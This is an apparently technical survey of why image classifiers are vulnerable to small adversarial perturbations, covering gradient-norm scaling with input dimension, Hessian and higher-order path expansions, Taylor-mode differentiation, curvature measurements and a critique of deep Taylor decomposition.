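The theorem of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues leaves out residual networks, because a skip connection has a fixed weight of 1 instead of a random one, but they expected the same principles to apply. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) supports this with attacks on a network of three residual blocks with random weights. The median ℓ∞ distance to an adversarial example fell like 1/√d, as the √d law predicts, while the median ℓ2 distance stayed constant.

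### Gradient size and vulnerability after training

Training makes the weights depend on one another and on the data, so none of these proofs applies to trained networks. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear in the same way.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues looked for a link between gradients and vulnerability in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, all with the same architecture of six convolutional layers and a linear output layer. They trained some networks with a penalty on the gradient, others on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, and others against PGD (projected gradient descent), an attack that takes several small gradient steps and keeps the total change within a set limit. They varied the strength of each method, then attacked every network with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range, a change too small to see.

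Vulnerability is the share of images whose label an attack can change. Networks with the same average gradient norm were about equally vulnerable, whichever method had trained them. Other attacks gave different levels of vulnerability, but it still rose almost linearly with the gradient norm.

They also derived a reason for the training methods to agree. Adversarial augmentation trains on the average of the loss at x and the loss at x + δ, where δ is the worst first-order perturbation. Substituting the first-order expansion gives

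½[L(x) + L(x + δ)] ≈ L(x) + (ε/2) × (dual norm of g).

For small ε, training on adversarial examples is therefore the same as adding a gradient penalty with weight ε/2. Augmentation with ℓ∞ attacks corresponds to an ℓ1 penalty, and augmentation with ℓ2 attacks corresponds to double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data. In the experiment, each kind of augmentation and its matching penalty produced almost the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability at every strength.

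This agreement is good evidence that first-order effects explain which networks are more vulnerable, but weaker evidence that the first-order estimate is accurate for a single image. In an experiment on 256 × 256 images, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the gradients at the original images were on average only half as large as those around them. As a result, the estimate was only about half the actual increase in loss, even for attacks of 0.08% of the pixel range.

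The link between gradients and robustness also appears in much larger networks. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) compared public classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy under attack is measured with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Network | Training | Average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient | Accuracy under attack |
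|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | Ordinary | 3,013 | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 57 | 35% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | Ordinary | 3,892 | 0% |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 37 | 56% |

### Do larger images make trained networks more vulnerable?

To test the √d law after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying each pixel into a block. They trained a separate network for each image size and strength of PGD training. The networks had equal numbers of parameters, with filters spread out to cover similar parts of the picture at every size. On test images, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √d and vulnerability rose with it, while accuracy on clean images stayed the same. Stronger PGD training reduced this growth and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

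Enlarging images by copying pixels adds no information, so the extra vulnerability must come from the network. A classifier that first averaged each block of copied pixels would have been no more vulnerable at 256 pixels than at 32. Real high-resolution photographs do contain new detail, so the team repeated the experiment with about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 merged classes, shrinking them from 256 pixels instead of enlarging them. Vulnerability depended on size in much the same way. This time, PGD training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, so the extra detail helped robustness.

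On the training images of the enlarged CIFAR-10 set, however, the gradient norms kept falling after about 50 passes through the data and no longer depended on d, even without any protection against attacks. On test images the norms rose with further training and still grew like √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training images, a network's gradients return towards their values at initialisation. Higher confidence on the training images may also explain part of the gap, since the loss gradient shrinks as the network assigns more probability to the correct class. In either case, the weight statistics at initialisation can't fully explain the √d growth, because the same trained weights produce it on test images but not on training images.

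In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test with modern architectures and real photographs. They shrank three image collections to between 64 and 400 pixels per side and trained 192 networks, each at a single size. For every network they measured the mean squared change per pixel that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images. If the change per pixel falls like 1/√d, its square falls like 1/d, so the mean squared change should fall 39-fold between 64 and 400 pixels per side, because d grows 39-fold. For the most robust network at each size, it fell about 6-fold on food photographs and over 20-fold on identifying which image generator had made a picture.

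The food figure follows a single architecture, because ResNet-50 with adversarial training was the most robust network at every image size. The generator figure combines several architectures, because the most robust one changed with image size. The spread is even wider when each architecture is followed separately with ordinary training. On the food photographs, the reduction was 8-fold for ResNet-50 and 28-fold for MobileNet, a small convolutional network. On the generator task, it was 132-fold for ResNet-50 but only 8-fold for EfficientNet, another convolutional network. Larger images did make trained networks easier to attack, but √d is at best a rough guide to how much.

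The trend can reverse when only the test images change size. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) reports that its adversarially trained classifiers were most robust to ℓ∞ attacks on test images 256 or 288 pixels wide, larger than their training images. This advantage almost disappeared for ℓ2 attacks when the attack budget grew in proportion to image width.

### Explanations based on the data

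To first order, the distance to an adversarial example is the margin divided by the size of the margin's gradient. The distance can be short because the gradient is large, as in the account above, or because the margin is small.

Bastounis and colleagues give an example of a small margin in which points are drawn at random from a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and the sign of the first coordinate decides the class. A classifier that outputs this coordinate is perfect, and its gradient has length 1 for every d. But the squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, so the first coordinate typically has size about 1/√d, and most points lie close to the boundary when d is large. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that adversarial examples can arise in classifiers without large Jacobians. In the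 sphere example, a step across the boundary also changes the true class, whereas an adversarial image of a dog still shows a dog.

A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues (2019) extends this kind of argument to any classifier, provided that each class is spread widely enough over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked this condition by measuring the smallest box, aligned with the main directions of variation, that contained all the images of a class. They had to add altered copies of the images to have enough for the measurement, so the volumes are rough. The box's volume shrank at least exponentially with the number of inputs. At such small volumes, the theorem's lower limit on the probability of an adversarial example is negative and therefore uninformative.

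Another explanation, from Haldar, Xing and Song's *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024), is that real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Estimates for MNIST range from 13 to 38 dimensions, out of 784. The training data contain little information about how the output should behave in the remaining directions, but the network still has weights there that an attacker can exploit. Haldar et al. prove that, for two-layer ReLU networks trained to convergence on clustered data, the ℓ∞ perturbation an attacker needs in these directions goes to zero as the number of directions grows.

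In one study, adding a plain grey border to MNIST digits made networks easier to attack, although the border contains no information. In the same study, networks trained to tell dogs from churches became more vulnerable as the image size rose from 64 to 128 to 320 pixels, even though the estimated number of dimensions in which the photographs vary hardly changed.

This explanation fits the enlarged CIFAR-10 images equally well. Copying pixels adds 193,536 input values but no new way for the images to vary, so it increases the number of unused directions along with d. The experiment therefore can't separate an effect of the number of inputs from an effect of the unused directions.

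*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares networks with the best possible classifier. In the simplest case, d random points in d dimensions each have their own label. The points lie about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest one tolerates any perturbation up to half that distance, or about 39 for d = 3,072. A network that outputs exactly 1 for the correct label and 0 for all others can fail after a perturbation whose size doesn't grow with d. To output 0 on every other point, the network has to rely on the small part of each point that is perpendicular to all the others, so an attacker only needs to change that part.

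Gao and colleagues conclude that the angle of the gradient matters more than its size. For a linear score, the angle affects how large the gradient has to be. The score must change by a fixed amount between two points of different classes, and this change equals the gradient's length times the distance between the points times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line joining them. A gradient at a larger angle to that line must therefore be longer to produce the same change, and a longer gradient brings the nearest adversarial example closer.

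## Second- and higher-order terms: paths that meet at a neuron

The Hessian shows whether changing two inputs together has more effect than the two separate changes added up. The input gradient can't show this because it adds up single paths. In a smooth layered network, the Hessian is also a sum over paths, but the paths come in pairs that meet at a hidden unit.

### The Hessian of a layered network

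Each path from xᵢ contributes a product of weights and activation slopes to ∂f/∂xᵢ. If another input xⱼ changes slightly, the weights stay the same, but the slopes change at the units that xⱼ can reach. By the product rule, the derivative of the path's product with respect to xⱼ has one term for each unit on the path. In the term for unit u, σ″(zᵤ) × ∂zᵤ/∂xⱼ replaces the slope σ′(zᵤ).

Now collect the terms for one unit u from all the paths that go through it. Each path has a part leading from xᵢ to u and a part leading from u to the output, and every first part combines with every second part. The collected terms therefore factor into four quantities:

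- Bᵤᵢ = ∂zᵤ/∂xᵢ, the sum over paths from xᵢ to the unit
- Bᵤⱼ = ∂zᵤ/∂xⱼ, the sum over paths from xⱼ to the unit
- σ″(zᵤ), the second derivative of the activation function at the unit's input
- Fᵤ = ∂f/∂aᵤ, the sum over paths from the unit's output aᵤ to the network's output

Adding up all units in all hidden layers gives

∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = Σᵤ Fᵤ σ″(zᵤ) Bᵤᵢ Bᵤⱼ.

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, prove this formula in matrix form. They compute the incoming sums layer by layer from B⁽¹⁾ = W⁽¹⁾ and

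B⁽ˡ⁾ = W⁽ˡ⁾ diag(σ′(z⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)) B⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾,

where diag(·) is the diagonal matrix with the given slopes. A similar recursion gives the outgoing sums. The formula also covers convolutional layers, since a convolution is a matrix multiplication with many repeated and zero weights.

Two inputs can interact only through units that paths from both inputs reach. If there are no such units, the inputs' mixed derivative is zero and their effects add. A shared unit contributes nothing to the mixed derivative if its activation function has no curvature at that point, as with tanh at 0, and the contributions of several shared units may cancel. In a transformer, paths can also meet where the attention step multiplies two activations. The product ab has a mixed derivative of 1 with respect to a and b, so the multiplication produces curvature even without a curved activation function.

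### The small network to second order

In the network f(x₁, x₂) = 2 tanh(x₁ + x₂) − tanh(x₁ − x₂), paths from both inputs reach both hidden units, A and B. At (0.5, 0) each unit receives 0.5, where the second derivative of tanh is −0.727. The units have outgoing weights of 2 and −1, and they contribute as follows.

| Unit | x₁ with x₁ | x₂ with x₂ | x₁ with x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.454 | −1.454 | −1.454 |
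| B | +0.727 | +0.727 | −0.727 |
| Hessian entry | −0.727 | −0.727 | −2.181 |

The sign changes in the last column because x₂ enters B with weight −1. The two units' contributions partly cancel on the diagonal of the Hessian and add off the diagonal, so the interaction between the inputs is three times as strong as the curvature in either input alone.

The strongest ℓ∞ attack lowers both inputs by ε. To second order, the margin then becomes

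0.462 − 3.146ε − 2.907ε².

The interaction accounts for three quarters of the last coefficient (2.181 of 2.907). The true margin reaches zero at ε = 0.1323. The linear estimate puts this point at 0.1469, which overstates the network's robustness by 11%. Adding the quadratic term moves the estimate to 0.1310, which is 1% too low. At ε = 0.14, the linear estimate still gives a margin of 0.022, but the attack succeeds.

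This happens because lowering both inputs moves unit A's input from 0.5 towards 0, where tanh is steepest, so the margin falls faster and faster. Unit B does not contribute, because x₁ − x₂ stays the same. If the curvature along the attack had the opposite sign, the linear estimate would understate the robustness instead.

### Three or more paths

For the third derivative, we differentiate the Hessian formula again, this time with respect to an input xₖ. The product rule changes one factor at a time:

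- Differentiating σ″(zᵤ) gives σ‴(zᵤ) Bᵤₖ, so paths from all three inputs meet at unit u.
- Differentiating Bᵤᵢ gives terms in which paths from xᵢ and xₖ meet at an earlier unit. Their joint output then travels on to u and meets a path from xⱼ there.
- Differentiating Bᵤⱼ gives the same arrangement with xᵢ and xⱼ exchanged.
- Differentiating Fᵤ gives terms in which paths from xᵢ and xⱼ meet at u, and their joint output meets a path from xₖ at a later unit.

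Three inputs can therefore combine at a single neuron, or any two of them can combine first and the third can join at a later neuron. A network with one hidden layer has only terms of the first kind, because it has no later neuron where a third path could join.

The general rule behind these patterns is the Faà di Bruno formula, which gives the higher derivatives of a composition g(h(x)). For the third derivative of functions of one variable it reads

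g‴(h′)³ + 3g″h′h″ + g′h‴.

Each term corresponds to a way of grouping the three differentiations. Keeping all three separate gives g‴(h′)³, the three ways of pairing two of them give 3g″h′h″, and grouping all three together gives g′h‴. In a deep network h is itself a composition, so the formula applies again to h″ and h‴, and so on back to the first layer.

The number of terms grows quickly with the order of the derivative. Paths from two inputs have one meeting pattern, but there are 4 patterns for three inputs, 26 for four and 236 for five. Each pattern occurs at many combinations of units. In a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units each, a gradient entry has a billion terms and the mixed derivative with respect to two inputs has about 10¹⁵. Most of these pairs of paths meet in the last hidden layer. The number of derivatives also grows. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the Hessian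 has 9.4 million entries and the third derivative has 29 billion. Bakker, Henry and Hodas (2018), in *The Outer Product Structure of Neural Network Derivatives*, wrote out all second derivatives with respect to a network's weights, but expected the formulas for third derivatives to become unwieldy.

### Hessian-vector products

To find the second-order effect of a perturbation δ, we need only the number δᵀHδ, not the whole Hessian. We can get it by taking the dot product of δ with Hδ, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves in the direction δ. In the small network, the direction (−1, −1) gives Hδ = (2.907, 2.907). The dot product of these two vectors is −5.815, and half of that is the coefficient −2.907 in the expansion above.

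*Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft, 2020) computes the product of the Hessian and δ exactly, using an algorithm that Pearlmutter published in 1994. The algorithm takes an amount of computation of the same order as one backpropagation. A simpler method approximates the product by calculating the gradient at x and at x + hδ, subtracting the first from the second and dividing by the small number h.

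We can also use repeated products to find the directions in which the function curves most. These are eigenvectors of the Hessian, which H stretches or reverses without turning. The eigenvalue is the second derivative along a unit vector in that direction. The small network has the eigenvalue −2.907 along (1, 1), where only unit A changes, and +1.454 along (1, −1), where only unit B changes. If we start with a random vector and keep multiplying by H and rescaling, the result turns towards the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. Mustafa and colleagues instead adjusted the vector by gradient ascent to make the product as long as possible, and found that ten steps gave a reasonable approximation. The Lanczos algorithm combines a series of products to find several of the largest eigenvalues at once. Granziol (2026) used it on the input Hessian of a 110-layer residual network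 in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*.

### Taylor-mode differentiation

Higher orders need another method, because repeated backpropagation soon takes too much computation. *Stochastic Taylor Derivative Estimator* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains that each new round differentiates every step of the previous one, so the length of the calculation doubles. The tenth derivative takes about 512 times as much computation as the first.

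Taylor-mode automatic differentiation avoids the doubling by carrying several derivatives through the network in one forward pass. The input moves along a line x + tv, and every activation becomes a function of the single variable t. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the first three derivatives of a unit's input with respect to t. The Faà di Bruno formula then gives the derivatives of its output, which Dangel, Zeinhofer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Taylor Mode Automatic Differentiation*, write in this form:

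a₁ = σ′z₁
a₂ = σ″z₁² + σ′z₂
a₃ = σ‴z₁³ + 3σ″z₁z₂ + σ′z₃.

The middle term of a₃ covers sets of three paths in which two meet at an earlier neuron and the third joins them at this one. The factor z₂ contains all the earlier meetings of two paths, σ″z₁ adds the third path, and the 3 counts the choices of which two meet first. One short formula per neuron replaces the long list of path combinations. A linear layer multiplies each order of derivative by its weight matrix.

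For the small network, take v = (−1, −1), so that t is the same as ε. The input of A becomes 0.5 − 2t, with derivatives −2, 0 and 0, while the input of B stays constant. The output derivatives of A are −1.573, −2.907 and 4.522. Doubling them and dividing by 1, 2 and 6 gives the coefficients of the cubic expansion,

0.462 − 3.146ε − 2.907ε² + 1.507ε³.

It reaches zero at ε = 0.1319, closer to the true value of 0.1323 than the quadratic estimate of 0.1310.

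Matrix multiplications take most of the computing time in a large network. If we count only these, one input gradient takes about as much computation as two forward passes. The other calculations compare with it as follows.

| Calculation | Method | Cost in gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian times one vector | Differentiating the gradient along the vector | 2 |
| Full Hessian for 3,072 inputs | 3,072 such products | 6,000 |
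| First three derivatives along one direction | Taylor mode | 2 |
| First ten derivatives along one direction | Taylor mode | 6 |
| Tenth derivative along one direction | Repeated backpropagation | 512 |

Taylor mode gives derivatives along a line, but combining the derivatives along several lines gives a mixed derivative. In the small network, the second derivative is −5.815 along (1, 1) and −0.727 along each input axis. The mixed derivative is therefore ½(−5.815 + 0.727 + 0.727) = −2.181, as before. Dangel and colleagues use a general version of this calculation for higher orders.

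### Recent cheaper variants

Most recent work on these methods comes from researchers who train networks to solve differential equations, where the training loss contains high-order input derivatives. *A Quasilinear Algorithm for Computing Higher-Order Derivatives of Deep Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2024) reports that such training becomes prohibitively slow beyond three or four derivatives with repeated differentiation. *Efficient Explicit Taylor ODE Integrators with Symbolic-Numeric Computing* (2026) describes a low-overhead engine, written in Julia, that computes higher derivatives for conventional equation solvers instead of networks.

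Shi and colleagues estimate a sum of many derivatives by running Taylor mode along a few random directions. The estimate is correct on average, and using more directions makes it more precise. They report that the method is over 1,000 times faster than random sampling based on ordinary backpropagation. They solved equations with a million input dimensions in eight minutes on one graphics processor.

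Dangel and colleagues reduce the computation without approximating. Many equations contain the Laplacian, the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. Standard Taylor mode computes it by carrying a first and a second derivative through the network for each of the D inputs and adding up the second derivatives at the end. But each unit's highest derivative depends linearly on the highest derivative of its input, as the term σ′z₂ shows, so the second derivatives can be summed at the start and only their sum carried through the network. This reduces the number of vectors carried from 1 + 2D to 2 + D. For the Laplacian, the resulting method is the same as the earlier forward Laplacian, which *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2024) had already connected to Taylor mode.

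On a five-layer tanh network with 50 inputs, computing the Laplacian took 0.33 milliseconds per input point with the improved Taylor mode, 0.60 with standard Taylor mode and 0.61 with repeated first-order differentiation. Standard Taylor mode had a clearer advantage over repeated differentiation at fourth order. Estimating a fourth-order quantity from random directions took 44 milliseconds per direction with repeated differentiation, 6.7 with standard Taylor mode and 5.1 with the improved version.

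These savings mostly apply to sums of derivatives, but an attack depends on the worst direction. In the small network the Laplacian is −1.454, because the eigenvalues −2.907 and +1.454 partly cancel. The Laplacian alone doesn't show that the curvature along the attack is twice as large. Hessian-vector products and Taylor mode along a chosen direction are therefore more useful for adversarial examples.

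### ReLU networks and softplus

Every term of the Hessian formula contains a second derivative σ″, which is zero for a ReLU unit away from its crease. So inside a linear region, the Hessian of each class score is zero, as are all higher derivatives. Terms beyond first order add nothing to the expansion, even when the next crease is close. This is why Singla and Feizi restrict their method to smooth activation functions.

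One remedy is to replace ReLU with softplus, (1/α) ln(1 + e^(αz)), a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as α grows. The Hessian then exists everywhere, and the path formula applies. Softplus differs from ReLU by at most 0.69/α, and its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1 around z = 0. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) notes that the second derivative of softplus peaks at α/4 when z = 0.

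But the expansion now describes the softplus network, and it captures a crease only if the unit's input is within a few multiples of 1/α of the crease. Suppose the small network uses softplus units with α = 10, and x₂ falls from 0 to −1. Unit A switches off on the way, and the first-order estimate misses the true output by 0.98. The second-order term corrects only 0.03 of this error. A larger α brings the function closer to ReLU but makes the correction smaller, because the curvature is concentrated in a narrower peak at the crease.

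Adding more terms doesn't solve the problem either. For a softplus unit with input z, the Taylor series converges only for changes smaller than √(z² + π²/α²), which is 0.59 for z = 0.5 and α = 10, but the input of unit A changes by 1 in the example. As α grows, this limit shrinks to |z|, the distance to the crease, so when softplus closely approximates ReLU, the series stops converging just past the crease.

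Smoothing can still help in training. Yu and colleagues trained image classifiers on adversarial examples, using softplus and two related families of activation functions with peak curvatures from 1 to 50. Accuracy under attack was highest when the peak curvature was between 4 and 10, which for softplus means α between 16 and 40. The result held for two architectures, two datasets and three training methods, though with only one training run per setting. They attribute it to the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, so the result is not evidence that smoothing makes a Taylor expansion in the input more accurate.

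### Curvature of the loss in a ReLU network

Even where the class scores are linear, the loss still has curvature, because it is a nonlinear function of the scores. For the squared loss L = ½(f − y)², Granziol writes the input Hessian as

∇²L = ∇f ∇fᵀ + (f − y) ∇²f.

Inside a linear region, the last term vanishes. The remaining matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, ‖∇f‖², and its eigenvector is the gradient. With cross-entropy and ten classes, at most nine of the 3,072 eigenvalues are nonzero inside a linear region. A measured Hessian can therefore have a few large eigenvalues because there are few classes, even if the network itself has no curvature there.

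Measurements often avoid this limitation by comparing gradients at two points a finite distance apart. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) uses this method because an attack covers a finite distance and the Hessian at a single point may describe only a tiny neighbourhood. Its measurements include the changes in slope at any creases between the two points.

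### Measured input Hessians

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured all 3,072 eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian with respect to the input for an 18-layer residual network, averaged over 100 CIFAR-10 test images. Only a few eigenvalues were large. The curvature fell sharply after they trained the network on adversarial examples for 20 more passes through the data.

The change in curvature also affected how well simple attacks worked. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, a single gradient step reduced the original network's accuracy to 38%, while 20 smaller steps reduced it to 0.2%. The gradient at the original image therefore did not reliably predict the best direction for later steps. After adversarial training, accuracy was 61% under the single-step attack and 57% under the 20-step attack, so the extra steps helped the attacker little.

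Curvature does the most damage when it is large in the same direction as the slope. Suppose that the loss must rise by c before the prediction changes. If the gradient has length g and points along an eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue ν > 0, the quadratic approximation puts the nearest adversarial example at the distance

r = (g/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

With g = c = 1, a curvature of ν = 4 reduces the distance from 1 to 0.5. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the alignment as the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the top eigenvector, averaged over 1,000 test images. It was 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 afterwards, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. Some of this alignment comes from the loss function, since the cosine would be exactly 1 with only two classes and no curvature in the scores.

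The size of the eigenvalues also affects gradient-based explanations, because a small perturbation δ changes the gradient by about Hδ. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) uses the largest absolute eigenvalue to bound how fast such an explanation can change under tiny perturbations.

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) studied the decision boundary, the surface where the margin is zero. For two convolutional networks and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they calculated the boundary's curvature at the point closest to each image. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. Many of the strongly curved directions were shared across images. They extracted 200 shared directions from 100 training images. For one of the networks, they confirmed that the boundary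 near unseen images also curved strongly along the leading shared directions.

They then measured how much of a perturbation's length lies in these 200 directions. The fraction was 0.64 and 0.60 for adversarial perturbations in the two networks, 0.25 for random noise, and about 0.10 for the difference between two images. Because lengths combine by their squares, 0.64 means that the shared directions, which make up 6.5% of all directions, contain 41% of the squared length. Adversarial perturbations therefore lie much more in these curved directions than random noise does, but more than half of their squared length lies elsewhere. Noise confined to the shared directions also caused far more errors than noise perpendicular to them.

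### Clean and attacked images

Fawzi and colleagues found that the average curvature of the decision boundary was usually negative at the point closest to a clean image, but positive for an adversarial image just across the boundary. This is because the predicted and rival classes have swapped, which reverses the sign of the margin and all its derivatives. The researchers used this difference to detect small adversarial perturbations.

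Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared derivatives at clean and attacked images. They wanted to explain why a little random noise often restores an attacked image's correct label, at least when the attacker has not prepared for the noise. They calculated the gradient of the loss for each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels, treating each in turn as correct. The predicted label had the shortest gradient on 99% of clean images but only 1% of attacked images. The eigenvalues of the input Hessian were on average about ten times larger at attacked images than at clean ones.

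Low confidence may explain much of the difference in eigenvalues. An attack that minimizes the perturbation stops just past the decision boundary, where two classes have similar probabilities. In a two-class ReLU network, the loss Hessian inside a linear region is p(1 − p) times a matrix formed from the margin's gradient, where p is the probability of the correct class. This factor is about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.25 at p = 0.5, so the eigenvalues would grow about 25-fold even if the margin's gradient stayed the same. Dziedzic and Krishnan also found that the unusual ordering of the gradients was more common for attacks with smaller perturbations, as one would expect if closeness to the boundary causes it.

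## Expanding a network layer by layer

The gradients and Hessians in the previous sections are all derivatives at a single expansion point, the input x. They describe how the output changes near x, but not how the output itself divides among the inputs or computation paths. In a deep network, the approximations they give may also be accurate only very close to x.

The alternative is to expand each layer separately and chain the expansions together. A layer is a much simpler function than the whole network, so its derivatives are short formulas. This approach involves more choices: the expansion point for each layer, the order of each expansion and, if we combine expansions around several points, the weight of each. These choices affect how the expansion divides the network's output.

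### Root points

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, wanted to divide a classifier's score for an image among its pixels. They begin with a root point, an input x̃ at which the score f is zero. The first-order expansion around x̃, evaluated at the actual image x, is

f(x) = Σₚ ∂f/∂xₚ(x̃) × (xₚ − x̃ₚ) + remainder.

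Each term of the sum is the relevance of one pixel. Ideally, the root point x̃ is the same picture without the object, so x − x̃ contains only the object.

For the small network f(x₁, x₂) = 2 tanh(x₁ + x₂) − tanh(x₁ − x₂), the root nearest to (0.5, 0) is about (0.430, −0.159), where the gradient is (1.140, 2.580). The relevances are 1.140 × 0.070 = 0.080 for x₁ and 2.580 × 0.159 = 0.410 for x₂. They add up to 0.490, but the output at (0.5, 0) is 0.462, so the remainder is −0.028.

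Montavon and colleagues advise against searching for the nearest root of a large network, because the search takes many evaluations of the network and may fail, since the problem is not convex. In the 2017 journal version, Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues add that the nearest root often looks identical to the original image, as Szegedy and colleagues had found. If f is a margin, the nearest root is the point where the smallest successful attack reaches the decision boundary. The difference x − x̃ is then a faint adversarial perturbation that shows no recognisable object. Deep Taylor decomposition was therefore partly a way to avoid adversarial examples rather than explain them.

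Sixt and Landgraf (2022) describe a more general problem in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. A first-order expansion of a deep ReLU network is only guaranteed to be exact if the root point lies in the same linear region as x, and these regions can be tiny.

### Passing relevance backwards

Deep Taylor decomposition starts at the output, whose relevance is the score itself. Suppose that neuron j has already received relevance Rⱼ, and that Rⱼ is a function of the activations aᵢ in the layer below. We choose a root point ã for this function and pass the amount

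∂Rⱼ/∂aᵢ(ã) × (aᵢ − ãᵢ)

to each neuron i below. Neuron i adds up what it receives from all the neurons above, and the procedure repeats until it reaches the pixels.

The root points of a single active ReLU neuron are easy to find because they form a plane. The neuron max(0, 2a₁ − a₂) outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Its root points lie on the line 2a₁ = a₂, and common rules choose different points on that line.

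| Rule | How it chooses the root | Root point | Relevance of a₁ | Relevance of a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | The nearest root | (0.6, 1.2) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| z⁺ | Shrinks only the inputs with positive weights | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| zᴮ, for pixels from −0.5 to 1.5 | Moves towards the pixel values that lower the neuron's input most | (0.571, 1.143) | 0.857 | 0.143 |
| Gradient × input | The origin | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 |

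Every row adds up to exactly 1, because the neuron is linear all the way to each root. We therefore can't use accuracy to determine which row is right, or even whether a₂ contributed positively or negatively to the output.

Montavon and colleagues choose a rule based on the values that the inputs can take. They recommend w² for unrestricted inputs, z⁺ for activations that can't be negative, and zᴮ for pixels. The z⁺ rule was already known from layer-wise relevance propagation, an earlier family of methods for passing a score backwards through a network. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) describes this family as a sequence of first-order Taylor approximations, one per layer.

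In a deeper network, a neuron's relevance also depends on the layers above it. In their simplest solution, Montavon and colleagues write the relevance as the neuron's activation times a positive factor, which they treat as constant. The rules for one layer then apply throughout the network, usually with the z⁺ rule in every layer except the first. Computing the whole explanation takes one forward and one backward pass.

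In one experiment, networks were trained to detect an MNIST digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9. Deep Taylor decomposition preserved the total relevance, whereas expanding the whole network around a nearby root lost much of it. On two large ImageNet classifiers, heatmaps from deep Taylor decomposition covered whole objects, while maps of the squared gradient put most of the relevance on a few pixels.

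Preserving the total is weak evidence, however, because each rule passes on fractions that add up to 1. Montavon and colleagues point out that assigning the entire score to the first pixel would also preserve the total and produce no negative values.

### The critique of deep Taylor decomposition

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that the explanations from deep Taylor decomposition and several related methods did not depend on the parameters of later layers. This happens because the z⁺ rule never passes on negative relevance. Suppose that neuron A passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while neuron B passes on 40% and 60%. If every layer has these proportions, where the relevance started soon makes little difference. After four layers, relevance that started entirely at A is split 57.5% to 42.5%, compared with 56.7% to 43.3%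 if it started entirely at B. The heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" can therefore look the same.

Sixt and Landgraf then examined whether the Taylor theory behind the method rules out such behaviour. They proved that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the region in which root points are valid. At each layer, the root must lie in the same linear region of the remaining network as the actual activation. In the single-neuron example, we could move to the root without crossing into another linear region, but in a deep network other neurons may switch on or off along the way.

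Their next results depend on whether the root point moves when the activation changes slightly. If the roots in every layer stay fixed, the relevance of the inputs becomes

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃),

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. With a root at the origin and no relevance there, this is the ordinary gradient times the input. All the intermediate expansions then add nothing to what a single backpropagation would have given.

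If the roots do vary with the activations, the theory allows almost any relevance values. With a single activation a, weight w and root ã(a), the relevance is w(a − ã(a)). Computing the relevance in the layer below requires the derivative of this expression with respect to a, which is w(1 − ã′(a)). This derivative is w for a fixed root (ã′ = 0), 0 for ã′ = 1 and −2w for ã′ = 3. The theory doesn't determine ã′, so Sixt and Landgraf conclude that choosing suitable roots can justify any explanation.

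Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function would remove the restriction to one linear region. But each layer's expansion would then differentiate the previous layer's expansion again, so a network of n layers would involve derivatives of order n. Sixt and Landgraf note that nobody knows how these chains of derivatives behave.

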